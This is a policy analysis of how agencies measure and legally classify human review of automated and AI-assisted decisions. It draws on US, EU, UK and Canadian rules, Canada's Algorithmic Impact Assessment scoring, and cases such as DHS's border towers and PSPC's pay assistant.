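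It is unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law required help that suited a person's needs, but the ministry adjusted the formula to put about 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15, and expected this to affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of unemployed people, even though their needs had not changed. An agency has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure *e*, *c* or *f*.

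### Testing the reviewers

When reviewers miss an error, they have agreed with a wrong decision, so an agency has to audit agreements as well as overrides. With the better software and the original reviewers, the benefits office has 485 overrides and 9,515 agreements. Auditing every override would show that 200 were right and 285 wrong, but it would reveal none of the 300 errors the reviewers missed.

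A random sample of 1,000 agreements would contain about 32 of those errors. Allowing for chance, the office could estimate that its reviewers correct between about 33 and 50 per cent of wrong outputs. A sample of 200 would contain only about six errors, too few for a useful estimate. When errors are rare, an audit therefore has to check many cases, and it often needs the same experienced staff as the reviews.

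*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts audits of automated decisions as part of the human workload. When it calculates the loss from ending payment reviews, it includes only the fraud that reviewers would have caught. A common mistake is to include all the fraud that gets through, which may be much more.

The office could estimate *c* with less work by planting errors. It could add 100 claims with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue over several months and count how many they corrected. If they corrected 40, the office could put *c* at roughly 30 to 50 per cent, which is about as precise as the estimate from auditing 1,000 agreements. Airport security services test screeners similarly, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage.

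The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, or the office will learn only how well its reviewers spot easy errors. The office also has to make sure no test decision reaches a real claimant. Reviewers who know about the tests may check more carefully, so the results may not show how careful they were before the tests began. Planted errors give no estimate of *f*, so the office would still have to audit overrides.

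In a blind second decision, another official decides the claim from the file without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. This avoids a weakness of ordinary audits, in which the auditor may defer to an answer on which the software and the first reviewer already agree. Someone still has to investigate disagreements, because the second official can be wrong too. If the only record of income in the file is mistyped, both officials will probably make the same mistake.

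### Deciding before the output appears

An office could require reviewers to make their own decision before seeing the software's output in every case, not only during testing. This may help because people and software tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Groups containing both were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI alone, because their different errors tended to cancel out. Faas and colleagues similarly argue that an overseer's judgement must be at least partly independent of the system, and that routinely approving outputs provides no oversight.

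Suppose the software is wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 claims, a reviewer working alone would be wrong on 1,500, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be wrong on 150 claims, and they would disagree on 2,200. Settling every disagreement correctly would leave only the 150 shared errors, but settling them by coin toss would leave 1,250, more than the software makes alone. To improve on the software, whoever settles the disagreements has to be right in more than about 61 per cent of them.

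This design prevents the output from influencing the reviewer's first judgement, but she may still switch to a wrong answer, or keep one, after she sees the output. A different official could settle disagreements between the reviewer and the software, though this would take more staff time. The reviewer also has to work through every file as if there were no software, which removes most of the time savings that agencies hope for.

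To save time, reviewers could independently check only the facts that decide a claim. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people, although just three of the experiments they analysed had divided the work in advance, too few to show a reliable benefit. In the benefits office, the software could do the arithmetic, and the reviewer could type in the income from the payslip before seeing the figure on file. This would take a few seconds per claim, and a mismatch between 380 and 830 would stop the refusal before the reviewer saw a recommendation.

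## When rules treat a person as the real decision-maker

An office can gain a legal advantage from having human reviewers even if they correct almost no errors. Many safeguards, such as a claimant's right to contest an automated decision or an agency's duty to test its AI, apply only where software makes the decision or contributes heavily to it. If the reviewer legally counts as the real decision-maker, those safeguards may not apply.

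Suppose an official in the fictional benefits office can override any of the software's recommendations, but accepts nine in ten after a brief look and studies only the tenth properly. If she wrongly refuses a claimant after ten seconds, he gets no careful human decision, and under some rules he also loses the protections that apply to automated decisions. Whether he loses them depends on the country, and sometimes on whether the software uses AI.

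### The US principal basis test

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21, set the test that US federal agencies now apply. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees those agencies. Under the test, AI is "high-impact" if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. An agency that uses such AI must test it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and let people appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices or stop using the AI.

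M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a reviewer does not exempt an agency from the requirements for high-impact AI. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The memo doesn't explain how much an output must contribute to become a principal basis.

Vought's memo also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including deciding benefit claims and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption by sending a written explanation to its own chief AI officer, and OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. The presumption is also weaker than it looks because the list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which is the point an agency would dispute.

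On a plain reading, the AI's recommendation is a principal basis for the benefits official's quick approvals, since she has considered little else. Her agency could argue that she has the whole file and full power to override the recommendation, but the agency's own staff would decide whether that argument holds.

If the recommendations came from a rules engine, the test would not apply, because M-25-21 excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A US version of Robodebt would therefore be excluded, but a US version of Australia's aged care algorithm might be covered, because one of its layers uses regression equations and the memo's definition of AI has no minimum level of complexity.

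Two tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), show what this exclusion can mean. Hysen (2024) described both in *AI at DHS* when he was the department's chief AI officer. The Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain a person ICE has arrested. Hysen left it out of the department's AI inventory because he concluded that it only automates rules written by people. The Hurricane Score, a learned model, predicted whether someone released from detention would stop complying with monitoring. Hysen applied the AI safeguards to it even though it was only one of many factors officers considered.

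The safeguards led ICE to run new bias tests on the Hurricane Score, after Hysen's review found that it had not tested the tool enough. Hysen says the new tests found no bias. The detention tool did not go through that review, though a wrong recommendation to detain someone is surely at least as serious as a wrong prediction about someone already released. Hysen notes that other departmental policies on technology, privacy and civil rights still applied to the detention tool.

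### The surveillance towers

The best-known dispute over the principal basis test concerns towers along the US border. Their sensors detect people, animals and vehicles, and an AI model classifies whether an object is a person. The system then alerts agents at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS. Agencies must presume that monitoring people's location for law enforcement is a high-impact use of AI.

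Hysen decided the towers did not meet the definition. He was applying an earlier memo from the Biden administration, which also used the phrase "a principal basis". CBP agents, he wrote, "review all image alerts to determine if any action needs to be taken", so the AI was "not a principal basis for a rights-impacting decision". He would have decided differently if the model had predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts had sent agents out without human review. Because of public interest in the towers, he told CBP to adopt the safeguards anyway.

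DHS has kept the classification. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) quotes a more recent inventory entry: the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item" of a kind it has learned to recognise. Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that the system also selects what to ignore. Agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so in her view the alerts determine where they go.

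Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* similarly argues that because the test refers to "a" principal basis, an output need only be an important factor in the decision, not the main one. The article adds that the whole purpose of the towers is to start a series of events in which agents find and detain people. Civil liberties groups also object that the towers take high-resolution images that the government could analyse later, according to The Marshall Project (2026).

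Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "basis". An alert prompts agents to look at a particular stretch of desert, but once they have the image, they can see for themselves whether it shows a person. If "basis" means the evidence for a decision, Hysen has a good argument. Otherwise, Froude's argument would make any tip-off or simple motion sensor a principal basis. But the definition covers actions as well as decisions, and the agents might never have gone to that spot without the alert.

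CBP's staffing plans strengthen the critics' case. In 2022, the agency wrote that it expected autonomous systems to "reduce the number of personnel required to monitor surveillance systems" (*AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, Washington Technology, 2026). With fewer people watching, more of what agents know about the border will come from the alerts.

However, the AI's mistakes are probably not the main problem here. An agent can dismiss a picture of a cow in seconds, and no one is arrested because the system missed them. Critics mostly object to what happens after correct alerts. Accuracy tests would do little about that, but an impact assessment would at least have to consider privacy and civil liberties.

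### Exemptions in the DHS inventory

Hysen exempted 27 AI uses in December 2024, including the towers. By January 2026, the department's inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not" to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, DHS's reason was that the AI supported a decision but was not a principal basis for it.

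Some exemptions are easy to defend. One of the 27 was a tool that warns work permit applicants when their photo is too poor to print. They can upload another or ignore the warning, and the tool doesn't affect whether they get the permit.

ELITE, a tool made by Palantir, is a harder case. FedScoop reports that it uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS exempted it because its outputs are "limited to normalized address data". Officers who act on a wrong address may turn up at the wrong family's home, even though producing address data sounds like clerical work.

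DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, months after the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that CBP had downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had deleted its published information on managing the tool's risks. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, complained that "the file gets thinner" once DHS decides a system is less risky. The missing reason is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which requires agencies to publish a justification for each such decision as far as the law allows. DHS did give a reason for downgrading a visa database, and it reclassified an airport screening tool as high-impact.

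Froude calls it a fallacy that people can review an AI output without being influenced by it. Experiments on automation bias partly support her, but the influence varies too much between settings to treat every output as a principal basis for a decision. An agency has to study how staff use a particular output to find out how much it influences them. Yet M-25-21 requires testing only after the agency has classified the AI as high-impact. DHS can therefore exempt a tool because staff review its outputs, without having to show that staff have ever rejected one.

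### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The article covers rule-based software as well as AI.

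EU data protection authorities have long maintained that an organisation can't get around the word "solely" by having a person at the end of the process approve everything, because token involvement doesn't count. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights because it said they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

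The Court disagreed with SCHUFA's view of its own role. It held that the concept of a decision is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that a computer did the calculating. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the effect on OQ was significant. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, at least where a lender "draws strongly" on it.

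If the CJEU had treated only the bank as the decision-maker, borrowers could not have gotten an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain its formula because it had not made a decision, and the bank could not have explained a formula it had never seen. The court avoided this gap by looking at an earlier stage, when a computer produced the score. No person took part in that stage, although a bank employee may have considered the application later.

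The employee's behaviour still matters as evidence of how strongly the bank relied on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the ruling depends on the factual finding about refusals. If banks had regularly lent to people with low scores, the Court might have reached a different result.

For the same reason, a court classifying the benefits official's decisions would need her approval rate for recommended refusals, not just her overall rate of nine in ten. Suppose the software recommends 8,000 grants and 2,000 refusals, and she approves 9,000 of the 10,000 recommendations. She could have accepted every grant but only half the refusals, or every refusal but only 7,000 of the grants. In the second case, a recommendation to refuse always determines the outcome, which resembles the finding in SCHUFA.

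It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies within one agency. The Court was worried about a gap between the organisation that holds the formula and the one that makes the final decision. The benefits office does both, so it can't blame a supplier's secrecy in the same way unless it rents the model. A claimant might do better to argue that the official's brief review was only a token one.

### The AI Act's exemption

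The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk of harm, including where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a later assessment. The exemption never covers AI that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or reliability.

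A model that gives each claimant a risk score would almost certainly be profiling them. The Act would therefore treat it as high-risk however long the benefits official spent on each file. A language model that summarises files is harder to classify. Its supplier could call the summary a preparatory task, but a summary that leaves out the payslip can materially influence the outcome. The European Commission's guidelines on such classifications were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Rule-based software is generally outside the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people.

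The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the delay law, appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the deadline. Garrigues, a Spanish law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date. Until then, benefits agencies in the EU can use AI to assess claims without following the Act's rules on human oversight, although the GDPR still applies.

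### Britain's meaningful human involvement test

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if the organisation made it with "no meaningful human involvement". This test has been in force since 5 February 2026, and anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

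Organisations now have more freedom to automate significant decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In a disability claim, whether the decision counts as automated or as made by a person can therefore determine both whether it was lawful and what the claimant can do about it.

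The UK regulator, the ICO, applied the test to recruitment software in *Meaningful human involvement*. Under the test, a person's involvement is meaningful if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers believed they used their tools only to support human decisions, but the ICO found evidence that many decisions were in practice solely automated.

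In one ICO case study, software labels job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. It also doesn't count designing the scoring as human involvement, because people did that long before anyone applied.

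The benefits official's quick approvals look much like those rejections. The nine claims she barely reads would probably count as solely automated, while the tenth would not. Two claimants whose files she handled the same morning could therefore have different rights, and the office could not tell them apart unless it recorded which files she had properly considered. The simplest solution would be to give everyone the safeguards.

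A brief review can still be a real check. If the payslip is on the screen and the only question is whether the claimant earns less than 500, an official can check that in five seconds. At least for simple claims, the evidence she looked at matters more than the time she took.

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets a higher standard for what reviewers must understand. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. An official can meet that standard more easily when the output comes from a written rule than when it is a risk score.

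The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to settle uncertain cases, or to exempt an arrangement that would otherwise fail the test.

The test for the intelligence services is looser. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Under that test, none of the benefits official's decisions on the ten claims would count as entirely automated, because the official had a chance to intervene in each one.

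#### The duty to inquire

An older principle of English public law applies however one classifies the decision. Under the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a public decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information needed for the decision. The law firm Browne Jacobson argues that this duty applies to councils that rely on AI. If a council can't say where an important input came from, or whether it is relevant and reliable, it may have trouble defending the decision in court.

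This argument could help a claimant whom other rules do not cover. If an official knows that an AI tool often omits evidence, but refuses a claim based on its summary without opening the file, she has arguably not informed herself. The same reasoning would apply if she relied on a rules engine that she knew was using old income data.

However, this is a law firm's argument about an old case, and the courts apply the duty leniently, normally intervening only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries were enough. A claimant also has to go to court to enforce the duty, usually without knowing what the official read. The duty is therefore useful as a last resort but a poor substitute for a duty to test the software beforehand.

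### Canada's broader rule

Canada's federal directive largely avoids the argument over who really decides. According to the Government of Canada, it covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. It applies to technology ranging from written rules to generative AI. It would cover all ten of the benefits official's claims, and would still apply if an official read every file in full.

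The Canadian directive's main exemption is for systems that only perform calculations or apply straightforward criteria from legislation. This is narrower than the US exclusion, because the directive can still cover a system if people used their own experience and discretion to write its rules. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, but it replaced officials' own investigations, so the directive would probably have covered it.

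Vought's memo exempts small, short pilot projects from the minimum safeguards, subject to conditions, whereas Canada's rules cover a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Canada's approach is easier to justify, because a person whose benefit stops during a trial is harmed just as much when the trial is small.

#### When an old system becomes a new one

The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. A department that significantly modifies an older system must treat it as new. The Government of Canada's examples include improving a system's analytical capabilities, applying it to a different group of clients and using it for another service. Security patches, routine maintenance and a simple move to cloud hosting don't count. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly changes how the system works.

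Suppose the benefits office bought its rules engine in 2012 and now adds a language model that summarises files. In Canada, the directive would probably then cover the whole modified system, including the old rules engine. In the United States, M-25-21 would apply only to the functions that use or depend on AI. The Canadian approach is better suited to errors that pass from one part of the system to another, such as a mistyped income.

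But the rule does not cover an old system that nobody has modified. A Canadian counterpart of the Australian software that unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments could stay outside the directive if it dated from before 2020 and had not been changed. The rule may also discourage departments from improving old software, because an upgrade brings new paperwork.

The directive's coverage also has large gaps. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes. It doesn't cover national security systems either, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can.

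### The cost of covering more systems

The table compares how the rules would apply to the benefits official. The last column assumes that a rules engine makes the recommendations and no AI is involved.

| Rule | Her quick approvals, with an AI recommendation | The same approvals, with written rules only |
|---|---|---|
| US M-25-21 | Probably covered, but her agency decides | Not covered |
| GDPR Article 22 | Covered if her involvement is only token | Covered on the same condition |
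| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Covered if the AI profiles claimants | Generally not covered |
| UK 2025 Act | Probably covered, judged claim by claim | Covered on the same condition |
| Canada's directive | Covered | Covered if the rules assist or replace judgement |

Broad coverage creates more work for staff. A Canadian department that significantly modifies a system has to update its impact assessment, and may also have to revise its privacy, security and legal documents. Staff who spend weeks documenting a harmless tool have less time to test a dangerous one. They may also copy text from one form to the next, which would make the assessments less useful for every system.

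Figures from DHS give a rough idea of the extra work. Applying the US safeguards to the 46 exempted uses as well as the 51 high-impact ones would almost double the number of systems that need them, and applying them to every active use would quadruple it. The department had already missed the April deadline for some of the 51, so the burden is real. But Hysen found it practical to require the safeguards for the towers even after deciding that they were not compulsory.

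Agencies can reduce the cost by requiring less for systems that can do less harm, as Canada does by tying requirements to a system's level of impact. The cheapest safeguards, such as telling people that software contributed to a decision and how to challenge it, could apply to almost every system. Expensive testing could be reserved for systems that affect someone's income, liberty or health. There would then be far less to gain from arguing that a person made the decision.

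Under Canada's approach, the benefits official's department could not use her presence to avoid the assessment altogether. The department would still have to describe what she does and judge whether her brief look protects claimants, since the approach doesn't settle that question.

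## How agencies assess the human role

If the benefits official worked for a Canadian federal department, the department would have to describe her part in the decision in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Departments complete this online questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they start using it, and they publish the final results. As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department does to reduce it. The answers produce a score that determines which safeguards the system needs, including whether a person must make the final decision.

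### How Canada calculates the score

Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The department's score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels. Level I (up to 25 per cent) means little to no impact, Level II (26 to 50) moderate, Level III (51 to 75) high and Level IV (76 and above) very high.

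The mitigation questions are scored separately, for a maximum of 77 points. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62 or more) deducts 15 per cent from its raw score, and a department that earns fewer deducts nothing.

Staff who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. For example, a department that has never studied how long the effects of its wrong decisions last would have to answer that they are probably brief.

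#### The questions about people

Only a few of the questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) concern the human role. To assess risk, departments state whether the automation is full or partial, whether the system makes assessments that need judgement or discretion, and whether it will do something no person does now. They also describe the system's role in a text box. To assess mitigation, they state whether they will log overrides, whether the audit trail identifies the authorised decision-maker, whether staff can give feedback on the system, and whether decision-makers get training about automation bias.

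The training question at least makes departments think about automation bias. But a "yes" shows that training took place, not that it reduced errors. The questionnaire has no questions about how long reviewers have for each case, which documents they can open or what share of wrong outputs they correct.

An earlier version also included a question about whether a person could override the system. The 2025 wording drops that question but keeps the one about logging overrides. A likely reason is that the government had proposed requiring an override option at every level, which would have made the dropped question unnecessary.

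The Secretariat gives the maximum score for each area but not for each question. Published assessments that used the earlier version show the points for every answer. In one of them, partial automation added 2 points and assessments requiring judgement added 4. Using data from several sources, using data from an internet-connected device and connecting to other IT systems each added 4. A Government of Canada assessment of an employment insurance system used yet another set of questions, and replacing a human decision added 3 points. If the current weights are similar, the score depends more on where the data comes from than on who makes the decision.

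### How a system drops from Level III to Level II

Suppose the benefits office's system has a raw score of 95. That is 56 per cent of 169, so the system is at Level III. The office also earns 62 mitigation points, so it can deduct 15 per cent. This leaves 80.75 points, or 48 per cent, which puts the system at Level II. Any system with a raw score between about 86 and 100 and enough mitigation points would also drop from Level III to Level II.

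Before June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but allowed decisions without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping this division, but added that people should take part in quality assurance for Level I and II decisions and be able to override them.

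The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its summary of the amendments in *Progress on AI in government* mentions transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but no change to who makes the final decision. The Secretariat's 2026 description of the assessment tool still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level.

The office can therefore avoid the requirement for a human final decision by giving good mitigation answers, even though a wrong refusal harms the claimant just as much as before. The office may also need less senior approval. Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official. At Level II, the older directive required no specific approval, while the proposed amendments would require it from an assistant deputy minister.

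There is a reasonable case for the deduction. A system with tested data and a good appeal process is safer than one without them, and human reviewers can add errors when the software is already accurate. Replacing a hurried human sign-off with thorough testing could therefore be an improvement.

The mitigation score doesn't show whether a department showed that its software worked well alone before dropping the human decision. In the earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximum score at 46, with 5 points in total for allowing overrides, logging them, naming the decision-maker and collecting staff feedback. A department could lose all five, still earn 89 per cent of the points from consultations, documentation and privacy measures, and then drop the human decision.

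The Secretariat states that taking the measures the directive requires doesn't change a system's level. But the questionnaire awards mitigation points for some of these measures, such as training and tests for bias, and enough points can lower the level. The Secretariat could solve this by basing the requirement for a human decision on the raw score and using the deduction to relax only the other requirements.

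World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that errors in such scores, or misreadings of them, can create risks. A reader who sees only "Level II" could conclude that the decisions have a moderate impact, when the system has a high impact and a deduction lowered its score. The published results list both scores, so a careful reader can tell the difference.

### An AI assistant for pay cases

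*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction*, a published assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), shows how a department can describe its reviewers. PSPC handles the federal payroll, and problems with its Phoenix pay system had created a large backlog of cases. The assessment covers an AI assistant for the staff who resolve them. The assistant started with cases more than a year old about employees who had temporarily filled a higher position.

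The assistant compares an employee's records with pay rules, summarises the case and recommends what to do. PSPC says it does not automate any decisions. Staff can see the steps behind each recommendation, check them and make changes. PSPC adds that staff need a solid knowledge of pay policy and law to judge the advice. The design is sensible, and PSPC describes the human role more specifically than just saying that a human is in the loop.

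But the only result PSPC reports is that staff spent an average of 22 per cent less time on each case. It gives no error rate with or without the assistant, and doesn't say how often staff caught bad advice. The assistant saves time because staff no longer have to look up information, yet PSPC relies on them to check the assistant's analysis. As with the Home Office's asylum summaries, some of the time saved may come from staff checking less.

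The assistant's raw score was 54 out of 126, or 43 per cent. Questions about partial automation and judgement accounted for 6 of those points, and questions about data for 31. PSPC earned 38 of the 46 mitigation points, just above the 80 per cent threshold. Three of the 38 came from stating that staff could override the system and that the department would log their overrides. Without those two answers, PSPC would have fallen below the threshold and lost the deduction from its raw score. The assistant would have been at Level II with or without the deduction.

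Some of PSPC's answers are hard to accept. It stated that the assistant would connect to other IT systems, but also earned a point for using information in a closed system with no such connections. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", even though the cases concern their pay, and justified this rating mainly by citing operational savings. Its explanation of the effects on health and well-being covers the staff who use the assistant but not the employees waiting to be paid.

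PSPC completed this assessment at the design stage, so it may have corrected the answers later. At Level II, at least one expert must also review the system before launch, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* treats experience evaluating systems from a "socio-technical perspective" as relevant, and that perspective should include how staff use the systems. A reviewer with that experience could reasonably ask PSPC for evidence that its staff catch mistakes.

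The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine learning tool that helps prioritise employment insurance claims give it a raw score of 30 and place it at Level I. Systems at this level don't need peer review, and the results don't require direct human involvement in decisions either. That may be fair for a tool that only reorders claims, but the order can affect how long someone waits for money.

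#### A limit that anyone can check

In *Uses of technology across the department*, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) says that software approves the eligibility of some routine visitor visa applications. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The department also states in *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* that its automated systems can't refuse an application or recommend refusing one.

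An auditor can confirm that the software cannot refuse applications by examining what it can do, without measuring how carefully officers work. This restriction also prevents officers from approving automated refusals without thinking. The software can still influence officers, who may be more suspicious of applications it didn't approve. IRCC could test for this by sending officers some routine applications without showing whether the software had approved them.

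### What to ask about a reviewer

European and Australian guidance covers more of the official's working conditions than Canada's questionnaire does. The most detailed guidance comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, real freedom to act and intentions that fit the job. In May 2026 the EDPS also published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Both documents cover systems with and without AI.

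The law is less specific. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't apply yet, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the difficult part is turning such ideas into a process that staff can carry out and document.

#### Authority

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stop it and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The EU's data protection guidelines also call for oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), builds on these guidelines and repeats their warning against "fabricating human involvement".

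Australia often uses legislation to give officials authority over automated decisions. A law that allows automated decisions can also allow an official to substitute a different decision, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2026 note advises officials on such provisions. However, an official can use this power only after learning that a decision may be wrong. If nobody routinely reviews the decisions, the official usually learns this only when the claimant complains.

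The EDPS checklist also covers the reviewer's practical authority. Her job description should state that she may override the system, and she should be able to halt it entirely without fear of reprisal if she suspects a wider fault. In the benefits office, an official who noticed an outdated income limit could then stop all the affected refusals instead of overriding them one at a time.

In Britain in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS report notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

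People with the authority to override a system may still use it to please their employer. The EDPS report describes a study by the European Commission's research centre of 1,400 professionals. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. An assessment should therefore examine staff targets and how managers respond when someone overrides the system.

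#### Information

Under Article 14, reviewers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do and interpret its output correctly. The EDPS checklist also recommends showing them the reasons for each decision in plain language and a confidence score, which estimates how likely the decision is to be correct.

A system can display reasons that don't help its users, as the 2025 EDPS report acknowledges. The report describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of a machine-learning model. When the model's recommendation was wrong, an easily understood explanation made their choices less accurate. Answering "yes" when asked whether a system gives reasons is therefore weak evidence of good oversight, although PSPC earned 2 points for that answer.

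A more useful test is whether the reviewer can check the output against other evidence, such as the payslip. Under the EU guidelines, she should consider all the relevant data. The audit trail recommended in Australia's 2025 guide could show afterwards whether she opened the payslip, but only if the software logs which documents staff view.

#### Competence

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EDPS checklist recommends training staff on cases where the system is known to have failed, and periodically testing how well they decide without it. It also recommends reconsidering the oversight arrangements after every system update, because the previous training may no longer apply.

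Even senior decision-makers can lack the training to use a tool well. The EDPS report describes a tool in the Basque Country that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Police used it first, and the courts later adopted it. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and were unsure how much weight to give them.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that assessments should cover the knowledge, competence and moral character of the people who intervene. Moral character is much harder to judge fairly than knowledge and competence, which can be tested, and a manager could use a character assessment against staff who override the system too often. Checking whether an official treats similar claimants alike would be a safer way to pursue the same aim.

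#### Time

The EDPS checklist recommends limiting how many cases a reviewer handles in a shift and giving her no other tasks while she reviews. The EDPS report explains that one time limit can't suit every task, because a person needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to decide whether the driver broke the law.

Article 14 sets no minimum review time, though a regulator could argue that someone given ten seconds to review a 40-page file can't oversee the system effectively. Canada's questionnaire lists service standards for timeliness among its protections for procedural fairness. These standards help claimants waiting for an answer, but a strict deadline can leave the reviewer less time to find a mistake. A department could describe the deadline as a protection without reporting how many cases each official has to finish to meet it.

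#### Evidence of effect

The EDPS checklist is unusual in treating oversight as something to measure. It recommends tracking how often reviewers detect errors and how often they override the system, then reporting the results to management. It also recommends planting errors, provided this harms nobody, and auditing a sample of decision logs. The sample should include favourable and unfavourable decisions, so that auditors can find wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals.

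The checklist recommends measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions, but it has no separate measure of how many correct outputs reviewers change to wrong ones. Its example of sampling 10 per cent of logs would give an office with 10,000 claims 1,000 decisions, enough for a useful estimate, but an office with 300 claims would get only 30.

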